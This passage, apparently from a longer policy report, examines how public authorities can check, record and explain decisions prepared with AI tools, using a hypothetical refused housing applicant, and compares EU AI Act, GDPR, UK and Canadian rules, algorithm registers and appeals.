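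The office must not use the tool's summaries to choose those ten cases. The summaries of the affected files don't mention a medical need, so the sample would miss the cases the office is looking for. The office could instead search the original files for hospital names or add a question about medical needs to the application form. Having people review only the outputs that a model is unsure about has a similar weakness, as the unanimous errors in Yorke's experiment showed.

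Because sampling does little for a person outside the sample, an authority should fully check each case where a mistake would do serious damage and be hard to reverse. In a benefits office, these cases would include refusals, cuts and demands for repayment. Checking every refusal is expensive, but it would have included Ms A's case. If a fifth of the 600 daily decisions are refusals, checking them all takes 60 hours a day, the work of seven or eight people.

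For most approvals, the office only has to check a sample. It can't skip this check, because people who wrongly receive money rarely complain, and the EDPS wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. Officials might also start approving doubtful cases to avoid the stricter check on refusals, and only a sample of approvals would reveal this.

### When two people check the same case

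The AI Act requires a second person to check results only for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and these are the fields where authorities have most reason to use such systems.

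The EDPS checklist would go much further, requiring more than one person to check independently any decision with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as a disciplinary measure or the withdrawal of funds. Nearly every administrative decision has legal effects, so applying this literally would double the work in the national benefits office to 600 hours a day. Authorities will therefore have to reserve the second check for a much smaller group of decisions. That group would include a decision to end Ms A's only income, but probably not a small correction to her monthly payment.

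Adding a second reviewer can make both reviewers less careful. The first may read faster because a colleague will look at the case again, and the colleague may trust that the first has already reviewed it carefully.

Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of the tool's errors. If two reviewers each keep up that rate and miss errors independently, together they catch 64%. If each relaxes and catches only 20%, they catch 36% together, which is worse than one reviewer and costs twice as much. Adding the second reviewer improves the result only if each catches at least about 23%.

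The objection is therefore a good reason to organise the second check carefully, but not to abandon it. At least one reviewer has to start from the file, because two who start from the same incomplete summary are likely to make the same mistake. The office could also send a random selection of cases to a second reviewer after the first has finished, so that the first does not know in advance whether anyone else will check the case.

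When reviewers disagree, the EDPS wants a documented way to resolve the disagreement, with escalation to senior management if necessary. If one official thinks the consultant's letter proves a medical need and the other finds it too vague, a third official could read the file and decide, or ask the hospital for more detail. The third official needs the legal power to decide the case, which a senior manager may not have.

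EDPS would apply the same procedure when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence in its output. This is harder to justify because a caseworker who follows the tool would finish immediately, while one who departs from it would have to involve a superior. The legal adviser suspected this imbalance in the Dutch welfare office. The official should be able to settle a disagreement with the tool by pointing to page 41.

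## Which steps to record, and how

An official who overrules the tool because of page 41 has to record that page so that others can check the reason. An official who follows the tool should also record the pages behind the decision. Ms A's city kept only her 60 pages and the signed refusal. When she objects, the review officer can see that the file contains a consultant's letter and that the refusal says there is none, but cannot see how that happened.

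### Four kinds of document

A log is a record that the system automatically makes of its inputs, outputs and use. In Ms A's case, a good log would show that the caseworker uploaded all 60 pages at 9:40, that the tool returned a summary without the consultant's letter, and that the official opened the draft at 11:02 and approved it at 11:06. This is strong evidence about the tool, because nobody wrote it to justify themselves. It is weaker evidence about the official, because it can show that they opened page 41 but not whether they read the letter.

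The decision record is the entry in the case file that shows what the tool contributed, what the human checked and why they decided as they did. Only a person can supply the reasons. If the official had read the consultant's letter and thought it too weak, no log could have shown that judgement. But people can also write something untrue, such as "file checked" when the log shows that nobody opened the file.

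The letter to Ms A contains the reasons the city is prepared to defend. It proves what the city told her, but not how anyone arrived at those reasons. For example, it doesn't show whether the official made up the false sentence about medical evidence.

The tool's documentation covers all cases at once. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists what such documentation should include for high-risk systems, such as the system's capabilities and limitations, its data and how the provider tested it. If the tests had shown that the tool drops one-page documents from long files, the city should have expected some omissions, but the tests wouldn't show that it dropped Ms A's letter.

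| Document | Who produces it | What it can prove about the refusal | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The system, automatically | The summary left out the letter | What the official thought |
| Decision record | The caseworker and the official | What they say they checked, and why they refused | That they really checked it |
| Letter with reasons | The authority | What the city told Ms A | How the false sentence got there |
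| Documentation of the tool | The supplier and the system owner | Whether the city could have known about the fault | That the fault affected Ms A |

Each document omits something that another can cover, so an authority can't make up for missing case notes with a longer manual. The ICO's *Documentation*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, similarly asks organisations to document both how they designed and introduced a system and how they explain its individual outcomes.

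### What to record in each case

Seven entries are enough for most cases. Each should answer a question that somebody may ask months later.

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Does a fault found later affect this case? |
| Input and instruction | Did the tool get the whole file, and what did someone ask it to do? |
| Output as shown | What did the official have on the screen? |
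| Sources the reviewer opened | Could the reviewer have seen the missing fact? |
| Changes made | Which words came from a person? |
| Agreement or override, with reasons | Why did the official think this result was right? |
| Who decided, and when | Did someone with the power to decide do so before the letter went out? |

Recording the version matters because a supplier can replace a language model overnight. If the system owner learns in June that one version dropped short documents, the city can use the records to list the cases that version processed. The ICO's guidance also suggests tracking what changed in each version, so that an organisation can explain why a later one might have produced a different result.

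Recording the input helps distinguish two mistakes that look alike afterwards. If the caseworker uploaded only 59 of the 60 pages, the remedy is a check on uploads, but if the tool received all 60 and ignored one, the tool needs fixing. The exact instruction is also worth recording. In the US humanities case, the court could criticise Fox's question to ChatGPT because his wording had survived.

The office has to save the output when the official sees it. Running the tool again later may not reproduce that output, because a language model can give different answers to the same request, and the supplier may have changed the model. If the screen showed only the first page of the summary or displayed a warning, the office should record that as well.

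A list of the documents an official opened can show which ones the official didn't read, but not whether the official read the rest. The official should therefore also record which pages support the result. The office can record changes by keeping the draft and the final letter and comparing them with a program.

Officials need to record their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the tool. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, first asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It later asks them to log reviewers' decisions generally, including what the reviewers considered before deciding. The second, broader log is better for Ms A, because her official overrode nothing.

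Most of the record need not take the official any time, because software can fill in the AI system's version, input and output, the documents the official opened, the changes they made, their name and the time. The official only has to write which evidence they relied on and why it justifies the result, since software can't fill that in.

An authority can leave out cursor movements, corrected typing errors and abandoned wordings. It also doesn't need a second copy of all 60 pages if the filing system preserves the originals and the record identifies them. But it should keep every summary or proposal that someone generated for the case, including rejected ones. If a caseworker ran the tool three times and passed on only the version that suited them, the review officer needs to know.

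Recording everything would make the important entries harder to find. If the national benefits office with 600 cases a day stored 200 events for each, it would collect 120,000 events a day, or 30 million over a year of 250 working days. Someone looking for the reason for one refusal would have the same difficulty as the tool had with Ms A's file, where one important page was among many bank statements. The office might then be tempted to use a language model to summarise the log.

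Simple decisions need shorter records. The EDPS (2026) checklist for EU institutions allows lighter oversight where the risk is lower but calls for proper documentation in all cases. For a parking permit, it may be enough to record the tool's version, the address it checked, the result and the official's name.

### Ms A's record, filled in twice

Here is the record for Ms A's refusal, with invented details. The facts are the same in both columns: the official read the summary and the draft, then signed without opening the file.

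| Entry | As a formality | In a form that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | AI assistant | Case summary tool, version 3.2 |
| Input and instruction | Case file | 60 pages, 14 documents. Instruction: "Summarise this file." |
| Output as shown | Summary and draft generated | Copies attached. Documents not used in the summary: cover note (p. 1), duplicate bank statement (pp. 22–24), hospital consultant's letter (p. 41) |
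| Sources opened | File reviewed | Summary and draft only |
| Changes made | None | None. The letter is identical to the draft |
| Agreement or override, with reasons | Agreed with recommendation | Agreed. Lives alone, two bedrooms: from the summary. No medical need: from the summary, not checked in the file |
| Who decided, and when | Housing team, 12 March | Names of the caseworker and the official. Draft opened 11:02, signed 11:06, 12 March |

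Most entries in the middle column are true, but the review officer couldn't learn from any of them what had happened to the letter. The entry "File reviewed" is false, and a reader with only this record couldn't tell.

With the other record, the review officer would find the letter within a minute. They would also know that the tool had received it and left it out, and that the official never saw it. The system owner could then search for other cases where version 3.2 had left out a hospital letter.

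This record might also have prevented the refusal. An official who has to write "not checked in the file" below a list that includes a hospital letter will probably open page 41 first. For the same reason, some officials would be tempted to write "checked" without checking. The office should therefore have the software record which documents each official opened, and managers shouldn't punish an honest "not checked" more severely than a false "checked". If many officials write "not checked", managers should look at the workload first.

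"No medical need" is also difficult to support with evidence because it is a negative finding. An official can cite page 7 for the rent, but no single page shows that there is no medical need. The form should therefore ask what the official searched for and where. If the official writes "Looked through the list of documents and searched for hospital, doctor and equipment", another person can repeat the search. That person will also find out if the file is a scan that the search function can't read.

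### What the rules require

The AI Act's main rule on logs, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates in use. These purposes all concern the system, and the article doesn't expressly require a log from which someone could reconstruct why Ms A was refused.

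Article 12 specifies a minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the necessary data depend on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. A supplier of a benefits tool could therefore reasonably log crashes and response times but not which official approved an output. A city that wants the log to include the official's name should require it in the contract.

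*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for the authorities that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a city whose tool runs on a supplier's servers may have few logs to keep.

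Six months is a short time to keep the log of an administrative decision. If the city refuses Ms A on 12 March and deletes the log on 12 September, she could object within a month, wait five months for an answer and go to court after the log is gone. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably require a longer period when the purpose is to help decide on benefits. The safest rule for a city is to keep the log at least until nobody can challenge the decision any more, and to stop any deletion once someone has objected. Data protection law may still limit what the city keeps.

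An organisation can keep logs and still be unable to find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. As evidence of oversight, it asks for a named reviewer, their authority and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, and it doesn't accept an organisational chart instead. The warning is about companies, but a housing office could test itself by picking a case from five months ago and trying to find the summary that the official saw.

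These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk benefits systems, do not apply until December 2027. They may never apply to a summarising tool if its provider successfully claims that the tool is only preparatory.

In the 2023 text of its Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to document the decisions of automated decision systems to support monitoring, data governance and public reporting. Departments must also make sure the data a system uses and generates can be traced.

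The phrase "decisions of automated decision systems" fits poorly with a tool like Ms A's, which only summarises and proposes. The Government of Canada's scope guide includes such tools in the Directive, but a department could argue that a summary isn't a decision and needs no documentation under this clause. The Government of Canada's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed changing the wording to "decisions and assessments". This would cover the proposal to refuse, though perhaps not the summary.

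The draft would also have required departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct faults. The records would help a system owner find patterns. But like other rules that demand reasons only for disagreement, the draft would have recorded when officials overrode the tool and not when they agreed with it, as Ms A's official did. The Government of Canada says the aims of the amendments adopted in June 2025 included better testing and monitoring.

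In the UK, ICO's documentation guidance is advice, and each organisation decides which of the suggested items it needs. The list covers almost the whole life of a system, from the alternatives the organisation rejected to how staff see error rates on the screen, but it is much more detailed about the tool than about what a reviewer did in a given case. The introduction to the full set, ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, carries a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, though the guidance is still available from ICO's *Artificial intelligence* page. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected the new statutory code on AI and automated decisions later in 2026. UK authorities can use the existing guidance as a checklist for now, as long as they expect to revise their forms.

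### How eCAT shapes the official explanation

The authority's software also influences what officials can record. In the United States, disability examiners at the Social Security Administration (SSA) must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) program for the first decision on a claim. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article by a data scientist, describes how it works.

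A regulation sets out five steps for deciding whether someone is disabled. The program takes examiners through these steps on screens with required fields, then turns their answers into a standard document called the Disability Determination Explanation. This document becomes the Social Security Administration's official explanation and an important part of the record that judges read if the claimant appeals.

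This way, an examiner can't easily forget a step, and a judge finds the same kind of information in the same place every time.

But the program also determines the order in which examiners consider evidence and which options they see. If the law allows an argument that doesn't appear on any screen, examiners may never consider it. The explanation will still look complete because the examiners have filled in every field. A judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or the software left no place for it, and the claimant doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

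Talbert's example is a change that came with eCAT 9.0. Without amending the regulation, SSA configured the program to stop examiners from inadvertently using medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a decision. This shows that SSA can use a software setting to block a way of reaching a decision. But "inadvertently" suggests that examiners had been using the rule by mistake, and preventing a known mistake is a good use of software. The example therefore doesn't show that SSA blocked something the law allowed.

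His example from immigration detention is stronger, as he acknowledges. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment program. According to a study he cites, this cut releases by half. A file made after the change would contain no recommendation to release, and a reader who didn't know about the change might think the person's assessment had ruled out release.

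An official can't record an option they never saw, so the missing information belongs in the tool's documentation. Talbert wants agencies to disclose which features open or close lines of reasoning, what order they impose and which parts shape the official record. He thinks major changes may need the same public consultation as a new rule if the system is mandatory, limits legally permitted reasoning and feeds the record that courts use. This seems reasonable for removing the release option. It would be excessive for minor changes such as moving a field to another screen, which he excludes.

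As a simpler measure in the meantime, an authority could add a field to every form for considerations that the options don't cover, and the system owner could read what officials write there. Many similar entries would show that a screen lacks an option. The authority should also keep old versions of the screens, so that a court can see which options an official had on the day of the decision.

### A dossier on the tool as part of the court record

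*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a new kind of administrative record for AI-assisted decisions in the United States. Courts there usually review an agency's action by looking at its record, which contains the information the agency considered and the reasons it gave. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this kind of review no longer works well when a model contributes to the decision. If a model has reasons at all, they lie in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret.

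His answer is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would have to add to the record whenever it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. It would cover at least these matters:

- the system's role, including whether people review its outputs and whether they actually use their discretion
- the origin of its data
- its measured performance, also for different groups and types of case
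- tests that deliberately try to make it fail
- the plan for monitoring it in use
- what someone can reconstruct about an individual output, and how reliable that is
- a log of changes to the system
- the people who own it, may change it and review its performance
- the limits that a supplier places on audits and disclosure

The amount of detail would depend on the stakes. A tool that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, and a program that sorts the post would need much less.

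Caputo would also require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect if a change significantly affects outcomes, the factors behind them or the people concerned. If the change in effect alters the legal standard, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule. Agencies would set some thresholds in advance, such as one for a change in the approval rate.

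An average can hide a fault that affects few applicants. Suppose 5% of applicants have a medical need, and an update makes Ms A's tool drop the evidence from 40% of them. The overall approval rate would fall by at most two percentage points, which might be below the threshold. The fault would stand out only if the office measured medical cases separately. Caputo's test for effects on different groups could catch it.

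Under the last part of the proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored its system to a set standard and someone independent had confirmed this. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Someone challenging the decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but a general claim that AI is unreliable wouldn't be enough. Auditors within the agency, outside government auditors and a central office for the riskiest systems would share the checking.

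This approach helps courts because judges can tell whether an agency tested its tool much more easily than they can judge the tool itself. It also helps the agency, which can use one dossier for thousands of decisions and whose honest testing helps its case in court.

In Ms A's case, though, the dossier would cover only one of the four kinds of document. It could show that the city had never tested for dropped letters, which would be a good argument against the city, but it couldn't show what happened to page 41. And if the tool had passed a proper audit, a court might presume that the summary was sound when it was in fact one of the few bad ones. The presumption would be much safer if it applied only where the authority also kept a decision record for the case, with a copy of the output and a note of what the official had checked. Caputo's proposal, which no court has to follow yet, is compatible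 with this condition.

### Why a complete record can still mislead

An official can decide first and think of reasons later. Caputo warns that if courts simply demand explanations for AI outputs, agencies will learn to write persuasive ones, which don't show that the system works. He notes that human decisions have the same problem. Recording the reasons before signing, with a timestamp that nobody can alter, prevents the official from composing them after Ms A objects. It doesn't make them sincere, because Holt could still copy a sentence from the draft at 11:05 and sign at 11:06.

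Reasons recorded on the day of the decision are better evidence than reasons first given at a hearing, because the official doesn't yet know which point will be challenged and so would find it harder to tailor the explanation to it. If the authority later adds a better explanation, it should keep the original and date the addition.

Letting a tool write the decision record is a more serious problem, though some offices will want to do it because it saves typing. The record might then contain the sentence "The official considered the file and found no medical need". The tool would have written this whether or not anyone had looked at the file, and a reader would mistake a language model's text for an official's thoughts.

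Models can also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their output, or cite evidence that doesn't exist. Caputo proposes making every explanation cite specific evidence and checking the citations against the record. This would catch an invented document, but not the false sentence in Ms A's letter, which has no citation because it says that evidence is absent. It is safer to keep the tool's text and the official's reasons in separate fields, label the tool's text, and prevent the tool from filling in the official's field. An official could still paste the tool's words into their own field, but a program could flag identical text and a quality checker could then ask the official about it.

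Tick boxes encourage a similar habit. After a week, staff tick "I have reviewed the file" without reading the words. A question with a different answer in each case, such as which page shows the number of bedrooms, requires more attention. Quality staff can check a few answers against the file and the log. If an official cited page 7 but the log shows they never opened the file, they probably copied the page number from the summary.

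Caputo also suggests looking for officials who approve cases faster than anyone could check them, or who never override the tool. Approval speed is a much more reliable sign, because a lack of overrides may only mean that the tool is accurate.

Officials will reasonably complain that keeping records takes time. With a target of 40 cases a day, they already have only 11 minutes and 15 seconds for each. If writing the whole record by hand took three minutes, the office would have to lower the target to 31 cases to leave officials as much time for the case itself. If software filled in most entries and the official needed only 45 seconds, the target could be 37. If the office adds the form without lowering the target, officials will have less time to read each file, and their reviews will get worse even though the records improve.

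The burden of keeping records can also grow over many years. In Caputo's account, procedural requirements have piled up until they cause delay, expense, defensive paperwork and a growing distance between government and the public. His example is an American air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number in it took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Each requirement may have made sense when it was introduced. An authority should therefore drop an entry if no reviewer, auditor or court has used it after a few years, unless it protects against a rare but serious failure.

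Privacy is a good reason to keep records short. A log that stores every input contains another copy of Ms A's dialysis letter, perhaps on a supplier's servers, where the technicians who maintain the tool might be able to read it. The city can reduce this risk by storing a reference to each document instead of its text, and by keeping the saved summary in the case file, with the same protection as the letter. The system owner rarely needs names to find out how often the tool drops a document.

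The log also records how long each official looked at each page. If managers use these times to rank officials, they will soon learn to leave a file open while they do something else, and the log will lose much of its value as evidence. The city could let quality staff look at the times only in sampled cases and after complaints, and tell employees so in advance.

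## Who can see the record and challenge the decision

The fuller of the two records shows that the summary left out the consultant's letter. Even if Ms A's city had kept that record, it would help her only if it reached someone who knew that the letter mattered. Ms A knows better than anyone that it did, but the city does not usually show applicants such records.

A decision is traceable if someone who wasn't there can reconstruct how it came about and who did what. How much of the record someone needs to see depends on what they must do with it. Ms A has to decide within the time limit whether to object, so she needs to know the facts and the rule behind the refusal, and which of her documents the tool left out. A version number would mean little to her. The review officer or court needs the whole file, the output the official saw and the official's notes.

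An auditor looks for faults across many cases, so needs the same entries for a sample of them, plus the tool's test results and change history. Journalists, councillors and voters need to know what the city uses the tool for, how often it fails and who is responsible for it, but they shouldn't see Ms A's medical letter. Even if the city publishes a lot about its tool, Ms A may still be unable to tell what happened to her application.

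### The duty to give reasons

Ms A's main protection is the duty to give reasons, which is older than any law on AI. In much of Europe, an authority that refuses an application has to give its reasons in writing. German law requires them to include the essential facts and legal grounds, and French law has a similar rule for many decisions. Danish law allows standard phrases, but the reasons have to be true and fit the particular case. The UK has no general duty, although many statutes require reasons for particular kinds of decision. Reasons help the person judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and a court can check them.

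Some administrative lawyers argue that a decision prepared with AI should meet the same standard as one drafted by hand, which is to show the person affected how the facts and the rule lead to the outcome. A lower standard would let an authority answer that its system is too complex to explain. A higher one would demand more than anyone asks of people, since a city doesn't have to describe what went on in a caseworker's brain when the caseworker drafts a refusal. A page of the model's internal numbers wouldn't give a refused tenant the explanation she needs.

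This is convincing about the letter. Ms A's refusal fails the ordinary standard because one of its reasons is false, so she can challenge it without any special rule on AI.

But the same paragraph is weaker evidence that somebody considered the case when a language model has written it. It was hard for officials to write specific, well-argued reasons without considering the case, but a model can produce them for a file nobody has opened. The standard for reasons written by officials relied on this effort without mentioning it, so an authority that applies the same standard to generated letters lowers it in practice. Questions at a hearing only partly make up for this. A review officer can ask a caseworker why they gave a letter little weight, but in Ms A's city nobody had decided how much weight to give her letter.

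Unlike a tool, a junior colleague who drafted a decision letter had normally read the file and could answer questions about it. A defender of the equal standard could reply that letters never had to name that colleague, but the difference still justifies telling the applicant what the tool contributed and what a person checked. It doesn't justify stricter rules for the reasons themselves.

### Rights to an explanation

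Some newer laws provide part of this information, but not all of them apply to decisions that a tool only helped to prepare. The leading EU judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the Court calls CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good.

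In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company owed CK a better explanation. The company provided nothing further, and she was still trying to enforce the ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be adequate. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

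Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This matters for public authorities too, because many use a supplier's software.

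Ms A's refusal letter already gives roughly the kind of explanation the Court suggested. Because it cites the missing medical need, she can see that the decision is wrong. She couldn't have seen this from a letter that mentioned only her two bedrooms.

However, Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing, including scores on which somebody else draws strongly. Ms A's city would answer that an official decided her case. She might do better with the ordinary right to see her personal data, which the Court treated separately and which applies whether or not the decision was automated. The city generated the summary and it is about her, so she could probably get a copy and notice the omission herself. But she would first have to know that the summary existed. The city also has a month to reply,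 which may be all the time she has to object.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was written to cover AI-assisted decisions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions that an authority takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, so it applies even if an official decides. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For Ms A, the explanation of the system's role would be the useful one.

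The right has several gaps. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that it doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as the water supply, can be restricted by EU or national law, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. This is the most serious gap for Ms A, because if the supplier of her city's tool successfully claimed that the tool was merely preparatory, it would not be high-risk and she would have no right under Article 86.

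The date from which people can use Article 86 is also unclear. It was originally 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they did not change any date they didn't specifically address. A claimant could therefore argue that the right already applies. An authority could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems means little before the rules for those systems take effect. The separate duty in Article 26(11) to inform people about the use of such a system has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

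Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the clearest rule for assisted decisions. According to Mondaq's survey of Canadian guidance, federal departments must tell people beforehand if an automated system will make or assist a decision. They must also publish a meaningful explanation of how the system works and explain to each client how and why they reached the decision. Ontario's similar directive, updated in January 2026, requires the provincial government to disclose the use of AI in such decisions and give people somewhere to ask about it, but creates no new way to have a decision reviewed.

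| Source of the right | Reaches decisions that AI only helped to prepare? | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty to give reasons | Yes | The facts and legal grounds, but usually nothing about the tool |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No, apart from some scores | How the system used their data |
| GDPR, access to personal data | Yes | A copy of the data, probably including a summary |
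| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Canada's Directive | Yes | Notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards |

Telling applicants that the city uses automated tools may achieve little on its own. If the application form contains a sentence about them, Ms A will know that a tool exists but not that it lost her letter. To find that out, she would need to see the tool's output, or at least a list of the material it used.

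Open Rights Group found that the Home Office still doesn't tell asylum applicants about its summaries of their interviews, so applicants, who know best what they said, have no chance to spot an omission.

A benefits office could close this gap fairly cheaply. Before refusing Ms A, it could send her the same marked list of documents that would help its caseworkers and give her a week to reply. This would delay refusals and give staff more post to read. Some tenants would never open the letter, so the caseworker would still have to check the file. But it would let tenants exercise their right to be heard at the point where the tool is most likely to have gone wrong.

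### What visa applicants could learn from official documents

Canada has published an impact assessment and a peer review of the system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with the questions applicants asked each other on Reddit. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums on immigration to Canada and used a program to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups dealt specifically with visitor visas. The researchers closely analysed the roughly 160 posts in these three groups, about 5% of the total.

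The official documents describe a fairly cautious system. It sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find that an applicant meets the eligibility rules. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the system's analysis. The model is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The peer reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

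The assessment gives little detail on which features of an application the model uses or how it measures complexity. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a longer written answer. The assessment also refers to bias tests and audit trails, many of which the public can't see.

Applicants on Reddit had other questions. One said a friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars when applying for a transit visa for a four-hour stopover. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets, and the poster asked whether that amount wasn't enough. Others asked how much money to show in the bank, whether a US visa would speed up the process, and whether to apply with their families. They also compared waiting times, because the official estimates weren't much help in their cases. One person had seen the estimate rise from about 210 days to over 390, while another had just received an answer after 270.

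Das and colleagues conclude that the system is transparent to the institutions that check it but not to the people it affects, who have to piece together the criteria from other applicants' experiences. They also criticise the assessment for rating the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Applicants described delays that affected job offers and weddings, and one, who was expecting a baby, wanted her parents with her.

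The study is better evidence of what applicants lack than of what the documents could give them. Reddit users aren't typical of all applicants, and the researchers didn't test whether people who had read the assessment understood it. The posts also don't show that the sorting system caused any particular delay.

If the department's account is right, an officer refused the transit visa, so the unhelpful sentence about insufficient assets was a human decision-maker's explanation, even if it came from a template. This is a problem for the argument that AI-assisted decisions need only meet the standard applied to human ones, because that standard can be very low in practice. An authority that wanted to improve its explanations would have to improve them for all its decisions.

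The department may have a good reason not to publish an exact threshold, since people could borrow money for a day to get the right bank statement. But secrecy can cause a similar problem. As the researchers point out, applicants who have to guess the criteria may tailor or even misstate their information, which gives officers more to check. This is hardly a problem in Ms A's case, because the published rule includes the medical exception.

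### A register entry and the questions it left open

A public algorithm register also serves people who have no case of their own. The Dutch municipality that uses the benefits tool Avola lists 18 systems in use and two withdrawn ones in its register. De Troya and colleagues tested how much outsiders could learn from the Avola entry by asking them to map the system around the tool.

The researchers drew a first map, mainly from the register entry, and printed it on a large sheet. Six of the study's eight participants, two from each group, corrected and extended it in two three-hour workshops. Finally, the researchers combined the maps and used a method from industrial safety to work out how the arrangement might fail.

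The entry covered the data that Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. It confirmed only with the word "Yes" that the municipality had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights. Participants couldn't tell who had done the assessments, what the findings were, or whether the assessments still applied to the current version. The civil society participants also couldn't tell what the tool's incident reports contained or what happened to a complaint. The municipal employees had to add the politicians who commission and approve the system.

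One of the ombudsman's researchers said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The ombudsman's staff wanted to know how the tool affected a particular citizen, and the register contained little about that. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because no public page could explain an individual's case without exposing private information. A page written for engineers, journalists and claimants at once would probably suit none of them. Auditors in Rotterdam found that their own city's register had no clear audience.

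Only six people took part and they mapped one tool, so the exercise can't show how good registers are in general. It also identified failures that could happen, rather than ones that had. But the participants knew more about algorithms or public complaints than most claimants do, so Ms A probably couldn't find what they couldn't find.

A register is still useful to people who act on claimants' behalf. An ombudsman who gets three complaints about missing letters could look up the tool and ask for its test results. For this to work, the entry should link to the assessments, give the date and version they cover, and name someone who can answer questions. Freedom of information requests can fill some gaps, although the civil society participants thought experts were more likely than ordinary citizens to use them. Nor can anyone request figures that were never collected, and this municipality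 kept no error rates for Avola.

Registers can also benefit the authority itself, even if the public never reads them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which filling in the entries made organisations take stock of their systems and risks.

### Whether appeals can replace review

An authority might reasonably ask why it should pay officials to check every refusal before it is issued if people can challenge the decision afterwards. The person who appeals knows the facts best. Ms A would attach the consultant's letter again, and a review officer could hardly miss it. The authority would also spend time only on disputed cases, whereas Berg may spend an hour reading a file to find that the tool was right.

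Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. They may believe the letter, miss the deadline or be too ill to deal with it. Some fear that a dispute will count against them later. In one of the posts about visas, a woman worried that another refusal could harm her family's future chances. People are even less likely to object if they don't know that a tool prepared the decision and might have missed something.

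People also have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour. If the tool leaves out a letter about a tenant's new job, she gets a supplement she isn't entitled to and the city receives no appeal. In planning, a neighbour may be able to challenge a wrongly granted permit, but no particular person loses from a wrongly granted housing supplement.

Together, the two gaps leave many errors uncorrected. Suppose the tool's omissions lead to 150 wrong refusals and 50 wrong grants a year. If a fifth of the wrongly refused tenants object and review officers correct 70% of their cases, appeals fix 21 of the 200 errors. Even if all 150 tenants objected, appeals would fix only 105.

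Appeals also give the system owner a distorted picture of the tool. An owner who learned of errors only from appeals would see only the mistakes that went against applicants, and fixing those might make the tool too generous. A fall in appeals could mean that the tool had improved or that its letters had become more convincing.

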